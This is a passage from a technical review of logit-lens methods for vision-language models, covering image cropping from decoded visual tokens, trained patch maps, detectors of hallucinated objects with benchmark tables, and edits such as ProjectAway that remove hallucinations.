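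The boxes were often more precise than a map at any threshold, but they missed more of the marked region. For a question about colour, a small piece of the object may match the answer best. Phukan and colleagues consider the missed area acceptable for users who only need to know where to look. The method doesn't help much with counting. When they compared the answers "3" and "2" to a question about the number of people, both answers highlighted similar patches.

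### Using the map to zoom in

Rough locations are also enough for cropping an image. He and colleagues extract the nouns from a question, find the cells that decode to matching words and crop the image around them. They then give the model both the crop and the original image, which helps when a detail is too small to see at the model's normal resolution.

On V*Bench, a test of small details in high-resolution images, accuracy rose from 73.3% to 81.7% for LLaVA-OneVision-7B, from 64.9% to 74.3% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 71.7% to 81.7% for InternVL3-8B. Thyme, a system trained with reinforcement learning to crop images itself, reached 72.25% with the same Qwen model and took nearly nine seconds per question instead of one. On three ordinary benchmarks, the method changed scores by no more than one point.

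Cropping is the most clearly successful practical use of decoded locations so far. It doesn't require accurate object outlines, and a poor crop does limited harm because the model still has the full image.

### Training visual tokens to decode correctly

Instead of changing the lens, a developer can train the model so that the ordinary logit lens works better. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, add a second loss to the usual next-word loss. For a target word v, let A be the visual tokens inside the object's bounding box and B those outside it:

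L = mean over A of [−log p(v)] + mean over B of [−log(1 − p(v))],

where p(v) is the word's logit-lens probability at the last layer. A token on a cat that gives "cat" a probability of 0.1 adds −log 0.1 = 2.30 to its group's sum, and only 0.11 once the probability reaches 0.9. Outside the box, a high probability for "cat" raises the loss. The two groups have separate averages, so a small object counts as much as a large background. For "a woman in a blue shirt", the loss applies to "woman", "blue" and "shirt" separately. The total loss is the next-word loss plus half of L.

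Esmaeilkhani and Latecki fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on RefCOCO, RefCOCO+ and RefCOCOg, which pair objects in COCO photographs with verbal descriptions. They also mixed in LLaVA's general instruction data, which has no boxes, so they applied only the next-word loss to it. They kept the unembedding matrix fixed, so training had to move the visual tokens towards the words.

The table gives the cumulative IoU in percent, which is the total overlap divided by the total union. SAM is a separate segmentation model that outlines the object in a given box, which here is derived from the map. GLaMM and PSALM are vision-language models trained for segmentation.

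| Method | RefCOCO | RefCOCO+ | RefCOCOg |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, original | 59.4 | 48.7 | 49.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5, next-word loss only | 61.2 | 50.3 | 51.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5, both losses | 67.8 | 58.6 | 60.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, original | 63.2 | 52.4 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, next-word loss only | 65.1 | 53.7 | 54.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, both losses | 71.2 | 63.1 | 65.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, both losses, with SAM | 80.1 | 72.6 | 74.3 |
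| GLaMM | 79.5 | 75.9 | 76.8 |
| PSALM | 83.6 | 72.9 | 73.8 |

Maps from the original models score 20 to 27 points below the best trained segmenter on each dataset. The extra loss roughly halves the gap for Qwen2.5-VL. Adding SAM nearly closes it, but SAM supplies the outline, so this result mostly shows that the map marks the right place. GLaMM and PSALM date from 2024, so the gap to the newest segmentation models is probably larger.

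The extra loss did not visibly reduce scores on ordinary questions. On VQAv2 and GQA, two standard question-answering benchmarks, both models scored 0.1 to 0.4 points higher than their original versions. LLaVA also became better at giving the coordinates of an object's centre. On 1,500 images with new kinds of objects, its median error was 9.21 pixels, compared with 12.95 after fine-tuning with the next-word loss alone.

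On POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if an object is in an image, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy was 93.87% with both losses and 90.50% with the next-word loss alone. Only the extra loss used the objects' boxes, so part of the gain may come from the additional labels. When the researchers trained Qwen only on the RefCOCO datasets, the difference was smaller, 87.90% versus 86.30%. The maps still worked poorly for crowds of people that filled much of the image.

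### Does a map trained to look right explain the answer?

Esmaeilkhani and Latecki describe the trained maps as more faithful explanations. A map explains an answer only if the model relies on what the map shows, and there are reasons to doubt that it does here.

Esmaeilkhani and Latecki decode the maps from the last layer, after which no text position attends to the visual tokens. The hidden states that produce the maps therefore can't affect the answer. Their analysis implies this, since it shows that the next-word loss sends no gradient to these states. At best, the maps indicate what earlier layers contain.

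Ordinary models probably produce poor maps because nothing in their training rewards them for making last-layer visual tokens describe their patches. If so, a messy map is weak evidence that the model has lost information about the object. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki instead blame the mixing of visual and text tokens in the attention layers, but they place the image before the text, so the causal mask prevents the text from changing the visual tokens.

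The original Qwen2.5-VL could evidently locate objects, although Esmaeilkhani and Latecki describe its maps as often poor. When the researchers asked it to write an object's box coordinates as text, its box matched the true one with an IoU of at least 0.5 for 90.05% of RefCOCO descriptions. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the extra loss raised the map's score by 6.1 points but the accuracy of the written boxes by only 0.9. For LLaVA, the gains were 6.6 and 0.75 points. The two measures have different scales, but most of the improvement in the maps doesn't seem to have carried over to the written answers.

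Applying the training loss at the last layer also changes the layers below it, and the better results on pointing and POPE suggest this can help the model. The loss can be useful for training even if the map is a poor explanation.

After training with boxes, an accurate map mainly shows that the training worked. A match is more informative in an ordinary LLaVA, because no one trained its visual tokens to decode to "cat" over a cat. To find out whether the trained model relies on the marked patches, researchers could replace those visual tokens before the first layer, as Neo and colleagues did, and compare the effect with replacing equally many tokens elsewhere. Images in which the map marks the wrong place would be especially useful, because researchers could then test whether the model relies on the marked patches or on those that contain the object.

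## Can the readout tell real objects from hallucinated ones?

The logit lens can separate real objects from hallucinated ones, though with many errors. It does better than the probability the model assigned to a word when generating it. Detectors based on attention, or on similarity between hidden states, usually score higher in standard tests. But some of them get much of their score from how late a word appears in the caption, which doesn't affect the logit lens.

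An object hallucination is the mention of an object that is not in the image. In *GLSim*, Park and Li (2025) had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 5,000 COCO photographs in detail. Of the objects the captions mentioned, 14,910 were real and 4,121, or more than one in five, were hallucinated.

### One number for each object

Jiang and colleagues condense all the readouts for an object into one number, its internal confidence. This is the highest probability that any visual token gives to the object's name at any layer:

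c(o) = maxₗ maxᵢ p(o | token i, layer l).

Suppose LLaVA's caption mentions a dog and a fork. "Dog" peaks at 0.31, on one visual token at one layer, while "fork" never exceeds 0.06. Jiang and colleagues use a threshold of 0.1 for LLaVA, so the detector classifies the dog as real and the fork as hallucinated.

Taking the maximum helps with small objects, because a single clear token is enough. But it also means that one stray high value can make a hallucinated object pass, and in LLaVA-1.5-7B the maximum runs over 18,432 readings. If each reading had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding the threshold for an absent fork, the fork would pass in 84% of images. At 1 in 100,000, it would pass in 17%. Real readings aren't independent, since a token's hidden state changes little from one layer to the next, so these figures overstate the risk.

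### The test on COCO captions

Jiang and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP caption 5,000 COCO images. They labelled the objects in the captions as real or hallucinated with CHAIR, which matches words in a caption against the objects that annotators marked in the image. As a baseline they used the output probability of the object's name, or of its most probable token if the name has several.

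| Model | Measure | Output probability | Internal confidence | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | mAP | 0.49 | 0.60 | 22.45% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | AUROC | 0.47 | 0.68 | 44.68% |
| InstructBLIP | mAP | 0.53 | 0.78 | 47.17% |
| InstructBLIP | AUROC | 0.55 | 0.83 | 50.10% |

The relative gains look large partly because the baseline was close to chance. With internal confidence, a hallucinated object still scores higher than a real one in about 32% of random pairs for LLaVA and 17% for InstructBLIP.

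The baseline may also have been unusually weak. Park and Li used the probability of the name's first token and got an AUROC of 63.7% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, compared with 72.9% for internal confidence, which reduces the lead from 21 points to 9.

On 500 images, internal confidence also beat the output probability for two later models, with an AUROC of 0.75 versus 0.66 for LLaVA-NeXT and 0.83 versus 0.73 for Cambrian-1. The mAP values of 0.95 and 0.97 mean little because more than 90% of the objects these models mentioned were real, and a random ranking has an mAP roughly equal to that share.

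### Names and thresholds

Internal confidence is measured for a specific word, so two names for the same object can score differently. InstructBLIP described one photograph as an American Airlines airplane on a runway. "Airplane" had an internal confidence of 56.59%, while "plane" had only 19.46%. At the 20% threshold that Jiang and colleagues use for InstructBLIP, the detector would accept "airplane" and flag "plane".

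When an object's name splits into several vocabulary entries, the readout uses the highest probability among the parts. If "hot dog" splits into "hot" and "dog", a real dog in the picture could give a hallucinated hot dog a high score. Later comparisons avoid this particular error by using only the first part.

The threshold also differs between models: 0.1 for LLaVA-1.5, 0.2 for InstructBLIP, 0.3 for Cambrian-1 and 0.4 for LLaVA-NeXT. AUROC doesn't reflect this difficulty because it covers all thresholds. Anyone who wants to flag objects in a new model's captions has to set a threshold first, preferably with some labelled examples.

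### A green jacket and green hair

Attributes cause a more basic problem, because a wrong answer can name an attribute that belongs to something else in the image. Phukan and colleagues give the example of a model that wrongly answers "green" when asked about someone's hair. The person's jacket is green, so some visual tokens decode to "green" and the logit lens supports the wrong answer.

Their method for mapping an answer onto the image, ContextualLens, can also detect hallucinations. For this purpose, it takes the answer's average hidden state a from one layer and the visual tokens' hidden states hᵢ from another, and keeps only the best match:

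score = maxᵢ cos(a, hᵢ).

Here, a can reflect that "green" is meant to describe the hair.

Phukan and colleagues tested it on the High-Quality Hallucination Benchmark, which has 500 questions in each of eight categories. They chose the layers using half of each category and tested on the other half. The table gives the mAP for Qwen2-VL-7B.

| Question about | Random ranking | Logit lens | Output probability | ContextualLens |
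|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 0.604 | 0.636 | 0.710 | 0.752 |
| Attributes | 0.812 | 0.830 | 0.839 | 0.911 |
| Comparisons | 0.548 | 0.558 | 0.567 | 0.685 |
| Counts | 0.804 | 0.860 | 0.956 | 0.889 |
| Environment | 0.600 | 0.465 | 0.633 | 0.682 |
| Relations | 0.592 | 0.572 | 0.647 | 0.655 |
| Text in the image | 0.740 | 0.793 | 0.860 | 0.871 |

The logit lens is barely better than a random ranking for attributes and comparisons, and slightly worse than random for relations. ContextualLens scores highest in every category except counts, where its maps also helped little.

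ContextualLens did less well on InternLM-XComposer2-VL-7B, where the output probability matched or beat it in four of the seven categories, by as much as 0.084 for text in the image. The samples are also small. If the random score equals the share of correct answers, as it should, Qwen2-VL answered 203 of the 250 attribute questions correctly, so that row of the table depends on 47 wrong answers.

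Phukan and colleagues left out the benchmark's object-existence category, which covers the task internal confidence was designed for. Their results show that the vocabulary readout is a poor check on attributes and relations, but they don't show which method is better at detecting hallucinated objects.

### Local and global evidence

Park and Li compared the methods on objects and added their own, GLSim, which combines two similarities. The local score begins with the logit lens. It selects the K visual tokens that give the object's name the highest probability, with K = 32 for LLaVA. It then averages the cosine similarity between their hidden states and the hidden state at the object's name in the caption. The global score compares that same word state with the last token of the prompt, which can attend to the whole image. The final score is

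GLSim = w · global + (1 − w) · local,

with w = 0.6 for LLaVA.

Park and Li illustrate the benefit with two hallucinations. A model mentioned a dining table in a picture of a birthday party. A dining table suits the scene, so the global score was too high, but no patch matched the table well. Another model mentioned a handbag in a picture of a motorcycle. The leather seat resembled a handbag, so the local score was misleading, but a handbag didn't fit the scene.

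In an example with invented values, a hallucinated table has a global score of 0.6 and a local score of 0.1, and a hallucinated handbag has a global score of 0.1 and a local score of 0.6. Their combined scores are 0.40 and 0.30. A birthday cake with 0.6 on both has a combined score of 0.60, so a threshold of 0.5 separates it from the two hallucinations.

The table shows AUROC in percent on COCO captions. SVAR is a detector that sums the attention from an object's name to the visual tokens in layers 5 to 18.

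| Model | Internal confidence | SVAR | ContextualLens | GLSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 72.9 | 74.7 | 75.4 | 83.7 |
| InstructBLIP | 81.9 | 78.4 | 83.0 | 85.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 77.8 | 76.9 | 70.1 | 81.4 |
| Cambrian-1-8B | 65.4 | 60.5 | 63.4 | 79.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 60.3 | 70.8 | 65.1 | 76.1 |
| InternVL3-8B | 63.3 | 68.8 | 65.2 | 73.2 |

GLSim performs best on all six models. Internal confidence beats the attention score, SVAR, on three of them but falls well behind it on the two newest, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3. On Objects365, a dataset with 365 kinds of objects, internal confidence beats SVAR on three of four older models, so the ranking depends on the data as well as the model.

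Park and Li attribute the weakness of internal confidence to overconfidence, because the maximum can be high even for a hallucinated object. Their results for LLaVA-1.5-7B support this. Keeping only the most probable visual token but scoring it by similarity gave an AUROC of 76.5%, and using 32 tokens gave 78.8%. Selecting the tokens by attention instead of the logit lens lowered the local score to 66.3%. The logit lens therefore seems more useful for choosing which patches to check than for deciding whether the object is there.

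Park and Li call GLSim training-free, but they tuned its layers, K and w on a separate validation set. It is also only slightly more accurate than asking the model "Is there a fork in the image?" for each object. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, GLSim classified 81.8% of objects correctly, compared with 79.5% for the questions. Accepting every object as real would be right about 78% of the time. GLSim is faster, however, taking 1.6 seconds per image instead of 8.1.

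In a smaller test by Park and Li, with labels from GPT-4o, internal confidence in LLaVA-1.5-7B reached an AUROC of 74.2% for attributes and 69.4% for relations. This seems to contradict Phukan and colleagues, but Park and Li averaged the scores over phrases such as "a red car", so the object's name contributed to the result. Phukan and colleagues scored short answers, in which the colour may be the only word.

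### A detector that never looks at the picture

*Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven detectors on six models, some of them recent. It added a baseline that uses only the position of the object's name in the caption and rates objects named later as more likely to be hallucinated. The table again shows AUROC in percent.

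| Model | Output probability | Internal confidence | GLSim | SVAR | Word position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 72.4 | 78.6 | 83.5 | 81.1 | 83.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 72.2 | 74.8 | 82.8 | 81.4 | 83.2 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 81.1 | 88.1 | 86.3 | 88.7 | 88.5 |
| InternVL2-8B | 64.3 | 77.1 | 79.2 | 81.0 | 77.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 66.5 | 69.1 | 64.7 | 79.3 | 73.9 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 65.4 | 69.8 | 80.2 | 76.2 | 72.2 |
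| Average | 70.3 | 76.2 | 79.5 | 81.3 | 79.7 |

Internal confidence still beats the output probability on every model, but on average it scores lower than word position, which uses no information about the image. GLSim no longer leads consistently and ranks last of the five methods on Qwen3-VL.

Internal confidence does somewhat better when the measure is precision and recall for hallucinations, which reflects how well a detector ranks the few false objects first. By that measure, it was the best detector on InstructBLIP and beat SVAR on both LLaVA-1.5 models, but it remained well behind SVAR on Qwen3-VL and Gemma-4.

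Word position helps tell real objects from hallucinated ones because models tend to hallucinate later in their captions. Chen and colleagues suggest that models describe large, obvious objects first and then small ones, which they are more likely to get wrong.

To find out which detectors depend on position, they deleted the sentences before an object's mention and recomputed the scores. They then replaced those sentences with text unrelated to the image, which removes the content but roughly preserves the position. Comparing the two tests on LLaVA-1.5-13B, they attribute 93% of the change in SVAR's score to position, along with 67% for GLSim, 20% for ContextualLens, and 98% for PAS, which adds up attention to earlier words of the caption.

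Internal confidence can't change in this test, because visual tokens can't attend to the caption.

A second experiment kept LLaVA-1.5-13B's captions but replaced the image with a plain grey one. A detector that relies on the image should then perform at chance. Internal confidence fell to chance or below, while SVAR and PAS barely changed. Finally, Chen and colleagues asked the model to describe the smallest and least obvious objects first, which moved many hallucinations to the start of the caption. SVAR and PAS then dropped to near chance, below internal confidence, ContextualLens and GLSim.

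Attention-based detectors outperform internal confidence on recent models when captions follow the usual order, but they may fail when the order changes. The reversal is clearest for LLaVA-1.5-13B, and Chen and colleagues note that the same prompt affects other models to different degrees.

*Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) gives another reason not to rely on the amount of attention alone. In the middle to late layers, real and hallucinated objects received equally strong visual attention, but only the regions attended to for real objects decoded to the object's name under the logit lens. This suggests using attention to choose the patches and the readout to check whether they contain the object.

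### Errors that begin in the visual tokens

Internal confidence measures whether the visual tokens support a word. If the model mentions a fork only because forks often appear next to plates, the visual tokens may not encode a fork, and the low score reveals the error. But if the image encoder has represented a leather seat in a way that resembles a handbag, the visual tokens can decode to "handbag" and give the wrong word a high score.

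*Same Attention, Different Truths* distinguishes two kinds of hallucination in a similar way. Some come from a confusing region and disappear when the researchers mask it. Others come from objects that usually occur together, and persist after masking.

Chen and colleagues tested how much the distinction matters for detection. They gave the model its own caption with a blank image and classed a hallucination as language-based if the model still predicted the hallucinated word. Internal confidence and the other detectors that use hidden states or attention clearly beat those based on output probabilities on these cases, but had no consistent advantage on the remaining hallucinations, which depend on the image. Language can contribute to those errors too, but the result fits the limitation.

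To avoid relying on misleading visual tokens, *Instruction Lens Score* (Lai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies the logit lens to the tokens of the instruction, such as "Please describe the image in detail", which come after the image and can attend to it. In a skiing scene, the readout from these tokens gave high probabilities to "people", "snow" and "ski" but a low one to a hallucinated "bag". Across several models, the maximum probability over instruction tokens had an AUROC at least 8 points higher than the maximum over visual tokens.

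Lai and colleagues conclude that instruction tokens filter out misleading visual information. Part of the improvement may simply come from the instruction being short, since a maximum over fewer tokens is less likely to pick up a stray value. Taking the maximum over an equally small random sample of visual tokens would test this.

### Trained detectors and combinations

The detectors described so far compute a fixed score, but a developer with labelled captions can train a detector instead. *HaloProbe* (2026) trains a two-layer network on internal signals and features from outside the model, and reports better detection than internal confidence on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The result for internal confidence comes from an earlier paper, which used 200 COCO images selected because they tend to induce hallucinations. The comparison favours training, but it doesn't show how large the advantage would be on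 ordinary photographs.

Chen and colleagues combined the existing detectors' scores more simply, with a logistic regression trained on 5,000 COCO images and tested on another 5,000. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, word position alone gave an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.51. Adding the attention scores SVAR and PAS raised it only to 0.53, and adding ContextualLens and GLSim raised it to 0.61. Internal confidence then brought it to 0.66, and two scores based on output probabilities brought it to 0.71. Internal confidence is weaker than several of these detectors on its own, but it evidently catches some hallucinations that they miss.

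## Can editing visual tokens remove hallucinated objects?

Editing visual tokens can remove most of the hallucinated objects it targets, but the new caption often contains others, so the total in LLaVA-1.5 falls by only about a quarter. Jiang and colleagues showed this in 2024 with ProjectAway, a training-free method that subtracts an object's direction from the visual tokens.

### Subtracting a fork

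To edit out a fork, Jiang and colleagues first need a vector for the word. They pass "fork" through the language model as text and take the hidden state t of its last token at a chosen layer. (The logit lens would use the word's row of the unembedding matrix instead.) They then run the model on the image up to an editing layer, where each visual token has a hidden state k, and compute the dot product k · t. If it is zero or negative, they leave the token alone. If it is positive, they replace k with

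k′ = k − α · (k · t / ‖t‖²) · t.

The term after α is the projection of k onto t, the part of the visual token that points in the word's direction, and α sets how much of it to subtract. The remaining layers process the edited tokens as usual.

Let k = (3, 1) and t = (2, 0). The dot product is 6 and the squared length of t is 4, so the projection is 1.5 × (2, 0) = (3, 0). With α = 1, the edited token is (0, 1), which has no component in the direction of "fork" and is otherwise unchanged. But for LLaVA, the researchers set α to 3.5, which gives (3 − 10.5, 1) = (−7.5, 1), so the edited token points strongly away from "fork".

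The edit multiplies the component along t by 1 − α. This factor is −2.5 for LLaVA and −0.5 for InstructBLIP, so the edit reverses the component instead of erasing it.

| Model | Layer edited | Layer that supplies the word vector | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 19 | 21 | 3.5 |
| InstructBLIP | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT and Cambrian-1 | 24 | 22 | 2 |

### Why a crude detector is enough

In their first test, Jiang and colleagues had both models caption 5,000 COCO images and used the human annotations, rather than a detector, to separate real objects from hallucinated ones. They then counted how often an object disappeared from the caption after the edit.

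| Objects edited out | Removed in LLaVA-1.5 | Removed in InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated, one at a time | 86.0% | 83.3% |
| Hallucinated, all in the image together | 72.8% | 74.3% |
| Real, one at a time | 6.9% | 16.2% |
| Real, all in the image together | 8.3% | 15.0% |

This asymmetry makes the method practical, because a detector that wrongly flags many real objects does little damage. If a detector flags 100 hallucinated and 100 real objects in LLaVA's captions, trying to edit them out one at a time should remove about 86 of the hallucinated objects and only 7 of the real ones.

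The researchers attribute the difference to hallucinated objects leaving a weaker trace in the visual tokens, which fits the model's lower internal confidence in them. Almost any edit might also remove a hallucinated object, because a word like "fork" may have only narrowly beaten another continuation of the sentence. The paper doesn't test this by editing out an unrelated word, such as "giraffe", and counting how many hallucinated forks still disappear.

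The total counts are more informative than the removal rates. When the researchers edited out all hallucinated objects, the number of distinct hallucinated objects fell from 4,372 to 3,348 in LLaVA and from 4,545 to 2,672 in InstructBLIP. LLaVA's total fell by only 23%, even though the edit removed 72.8% of the objects it targeted. About 1,190 of the original hallucinations must have remained, so roughly 2,160 of the hallucinations in the new captions were not in the old captions. The number of real objects barely changed, from 15,053 to 15,061.

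The choice of word vector evidently matters, because disturbing the captions can't by itself explain the lower totals. Editing out real objects also disturbs the captions, but it raised the number of hallucinated objects to 4,583 in LLaVA and 5,078 in InstructBLIP.

### The full method on COCO captions

The usual measure for such tests is CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which also supplied the labels in the detection tests. It has two versions:

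CHAIR_S = captions with a hallucinated object ÷ all captions

CHAIR_I = hallucinated objects ÷ all objects mentioned

Suppose one caption mentions a dog, a sofa and a fork, and another mentions a bus and a car. If only the fork is hallucinated, CHAIR_S is 50% (one of two captions) and CHAIR_I is 20% (one of five objects). Lower scores are better on both metrics.

For the full method, Jiang and colleagues replaced the annotations with their internal-confidence detector and edited out every object it flagged. They captioned 500 COCO validation images using beam search, which keeps several candidate texts and returns the most probable one. Ordinary beam search is therefore the fairest baseline. OPERA, an earlier method, penalises attention patterns that tend to precede hallucinations.

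| Model | Method | CHAIR_S (%) | CHAIR_I (%) | Hallucinated objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | Beam search | 52.4 | 15.0 | 583 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | OPERA | 44.8 | 12.8 | 462 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | ProjectAway | 42.0 | 12.2 | 444 |
| InstructBLIP | Beam search | 53.4 | 14.6 | 564 |
| InstructBLIP | OPERA | 45.6 | 13.9 | 472 |
| InstructBLIP | ProjectAway | 43.8 | 12.5 | 419 |

The two CHAIR labels appear to be swapped in the original table, which lists LLaVA with beam search at a CHAIR_I of 52.4 and a CHAIR_S of 15.0. In the same paper's test on 5,000 images, the unedited LLaVA has a CHAIR_I of 14.6 and a CHAIR_S of 51.1. *Hallucination-aware intermediate representation edit in large vision-language models* (Suo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also quotes the ProjectAway scores in the order used here.

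The counts don't depend on the labels. ProjectAway reduced the number of hallucinated objects by 23.8% in LLaVA and 25.7% in InstructBLIP compared with beam search. It produced 53 fewer than OPERA in InstructBLIP but only 18 fewer in LLaVA, a difference too small to tell which method is better there.

The table doesn't include the number of real objects, but the other columns allow an estimate. If the count in the last column is the numerator of CHAIR_I, LLaVA's captions mentioned about 3,890 objects with beam search and 3,640 with ProjectAway. Subtracting the hallucinated ones gives a drop of about 3% in mentions of real objects for LLaVA, and the same calculation gives about 11% for InstructBLIP. These figures may include repeated mentions of the same object, so the loss of distinct objects could be smaller. Still, the full method may remove more real objects than the test with human annotations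 suggests, because it also edits out those that the detector flags by mistake.

### Tuning and side effects

To choose the layers, Jiang and colleagues tried every combination of editing layer and word-vector layer, including the model's input, on 500 COCO training images with at least one hallucination. They rejected any combination that reduced the number of real objects. In LLaVA, the middle layers worked best. In InstructBLIP, most combinations failed this check, and only very early layers worked well. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning may have aligned LLaVA's visual tokens more closely with words, whereas InstructBLIP's language model never trained on images.

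Increasing α removed more hallucinations, but at high values the captions became nonsense and mentioned no objects, real or hallucinated. Such captions would score well on CHAIR_S because they contain no hallucinated objects. A method can also improve its score by making captions shorter or vaguer.

A fair test therefore also needs to measure recall, the share of objects in the image that the caption mentions. *Attention Reallocation* (2025), which describes a different way to reduce hallucinations, combines precision and recall in an F1 score and reports a broad trade-off between F1 and CHAIR. At equal F1 on Qwen2-VL, its method lowers CHAIR_S from 30.0 to 21.0 and CHAIR_I from 8.9 to 5.9.

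ProjectAway was both tuned and tested on COCO. The validation images were new, and the 23.8% reduction on them was close to the 25.7% reached by the best layer combination during tuning, so the settings don't seem to fit only the tuning images. But the scenes were of the same kind, with the same 80 labelled classes. Outside COCO, the paper gives no success rate, only examples, including pictures from a 24-image collection and some corrected errors about colours and numbers.

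### What a successful edit shows about the cause

ProjectAway changes only the visual tokens. When a fork disappears from the caption after this edit, we can infer that the visual tokens can affect whether the model mentions a fork, but not that they caused the hallucination.

Suppose a model mentions a fork whenever the total evidence for it exceeds 1. The plates and table in the scene contribute 1.4, and the visual tokens for the fork contribute 0.2. Erasing the visual part with α = 1 leaves 1.4, so the model still mentions the fork. With α = 3.5, the visual part becomes −0.5 and the total falls to 0.9, so the fork disappears, even though the context alone was enough to produce it.

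Results at α = 1 would therefore be more informative about the cause. The removal rate rose with α, so at least part of the method's success probably comes from pushing the tokens in the opposite direction.

*Same Attention, Different Truths* gives another reason for caution. Masking a few image patches eliminated about two thirds of LLaVA-1.5's hallucinations in its test. ProjectAway removed 86% of hallucinated objects when targeting them one at a time. If the two samples are comparable, ProjectAway must also remove more than half of the hallucinations that survive masking. The comparison is rough because the prompts and images differed, and masking a few patches may leave other visual evidence in place.

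In LLaVA, 93% of real objects stayed in the caption even though the edit reversed their word's direction in every visual token that pointed towards it. One likely reason is that the edit comes at layer 19, so the text positions can still attend to the unedited tokens in earlier layers. This explanation works less well for InstructBLIP, where the edit comes at layer 1 and 84% of real objects still stayed in the caption. The models probably also recognise real objects from information in other directions, which a single word vector doesn't capture.

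### Tests on other models

Jiang and colleagues repeated the full method on two later models, using the same 500 images.

| Model | Method | CHAIR_S (%) | CHAIR_I (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | Beam search | 23.8 | 6.8 | 63.12 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | ProjectAway | 17.2 | 5.52 | 63.12 |
| Cambrian-1 | Beam search | 9.2 | 3.27 | 53.28 |
| Cambrian-1 | ProjectAway | 6.6 | 2.7 | 53.28 |

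CHAIR_S fell by 28% in both models, which is close to the relative drop in the number of hallucinated objects in the older models. But Cambrian-1 hallucinates so rarely that the improvement amounts to 13 captions. Recall is also identical to two decimal places before and after the edit in both models, which is surprising because the edit normally changes which objects a caption mentions.

Suo and colleagues ran the closest thing to an independent test, combining ProjectAway with their own method on LLaVA-1.5. Their method edits the hidden states at text positions with a small network, which learns from pairs of clear and noisy images what distinguishes a faithful state from a hallucinated one. Adding ProjectAway to this method lowered CHAIR_S from 30.2 to 27.6 and CHAIR_I from 9.7 to 8.3, so editing the visual tokens seems to help somewhat even when the text positions have already been corrected.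 Their comparison with ProjectAway alone is less useful, because the scores it lists for LLaVA are the ones Jiang and colleagues published for InstructBLIP.

Nobody appears to have published a test of ProjectAway on Qwen2.5-VL or a newer model. The "Jiang et al." method in Hu and colleagues' comparisons is an attention-based method by a different group from the one behind ProjectAway.

Other methods that act on a flagged object have reached Qwen2-VL. *Same Attention, Different Truths* masks the image patches that received the most attention when the model produced the suspect word. If the word still appears in the new caption, the method mixes a logit-lens readout into the model's output:

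new logits = (1 − w) · W_U h + w · z,

where h is the hidden state of the most attended visual token, z the model's usual logits for the masked image, and w a weight between 0 and 1. Words that the patch supports gain ground against words that only the context suggests. CHAIR_S fell from 49.8 to 26.8 in LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 31.4 to 24.0 in Qwen2-VL-7B. On AMBER, another set of annotated images, LLaVA's captions covered as many real objects as before. The Qwen result is only slightly better than the 24.7 of an existing method that amplifies attention to the image.

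### Removing what all captions have in common

ProjectAway needs to know which object to remove, whereas the debiasing method in *When Language Overwrites Vision* removes the same few caption-derived directions from the visual tokens of every image. This debiasing changes the readout and also reduces hallucinations in the models' captions.

| Model | Version | CHAIR_S (%) | CHAIR_I (%) | Recall (%) | POPE | MMBench |
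|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Original | 35.2 | 10.4 | 67.1 | 87.3 | 81.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Debiased | 29.8 | 8.2 | 67.5 | 88.4 | 83.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Original | 52.8 | 15.8 | 77.9 | 82.8 | 62.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Debiased | 45.6 | 13.0 | 75.1 | 83.8 | 63.7 |

POPE consists of questions about whether an object is in the image, and MMBench tests general abilities. The result for Qwen2.5-VL is more convincing because recall did not fall, whereas four competing methods lowered it to between 58.5% and 65.3%. In LLaVA, recall dropped by 2.8 points, so the captions may contain fewer hallucinated objects partly because they mention fewer objects overall.

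The researchers also selected images that contain a dining table but lack objects that often appear with one, such as a person, cup or bottle. On average, debiasing more than halved the rate at which the model hallucinated these missing objects. This supports their view that the removed directions carry expectations from language, though the method could also have had this effect by making the visual evidence clearer.

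In a cleaner comparison, the researchers fine-tuned only the connector, with and without removing the top two directions from its output. They then used a language model to rate how well the captions matched reference texts. On satellite images and on photographs containing text, the version with the directions removed scored 1.65 to 3.5 points higher out of 100 for both models. Since the data and amount of training were the same, the removal probably caused the improvement.

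### Adding information instead of removing it

Some errors occur because the visual tokens don't identify an object clearly enough. In a driving scene, LLaVA-1.5 called a bollard a traffic light. Hu and colleagues designed their add-on module for such errors with rare objects. They learn one vector per object class from example images and lists of synonyms. The module then compares each visual token with these vectors and adds a suitable mixture of them:

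new token = old token + attention(old token, class vectors).

They train the module on questions and answers while keeping the vision-language model fixed. They also use the class vectors to detect likely objects and add the names of the top three to the prompt as hints. The table shows how closely the answers matched reference answers, on a scale from 1 to 100.

| Model | Driving scenes, before | Driving scenes, after | Satellite images, before | Satellite images, after |
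|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 46.5 | 72.8 | 20.9 | 33.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 50.8 | 71.2 | 23.7 | 34.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 67.9 | 75.4 | 27.4 | 39.3 |
| InternVL3-8B | 65.4 | 74.2 | 37.4 | 48.2 |

Most of the gain for LLaVA-1.5-7B in driving scenes came from changing the visual tokens, which alone raised the score to 70.2. The hints alone raised it to 55.8.

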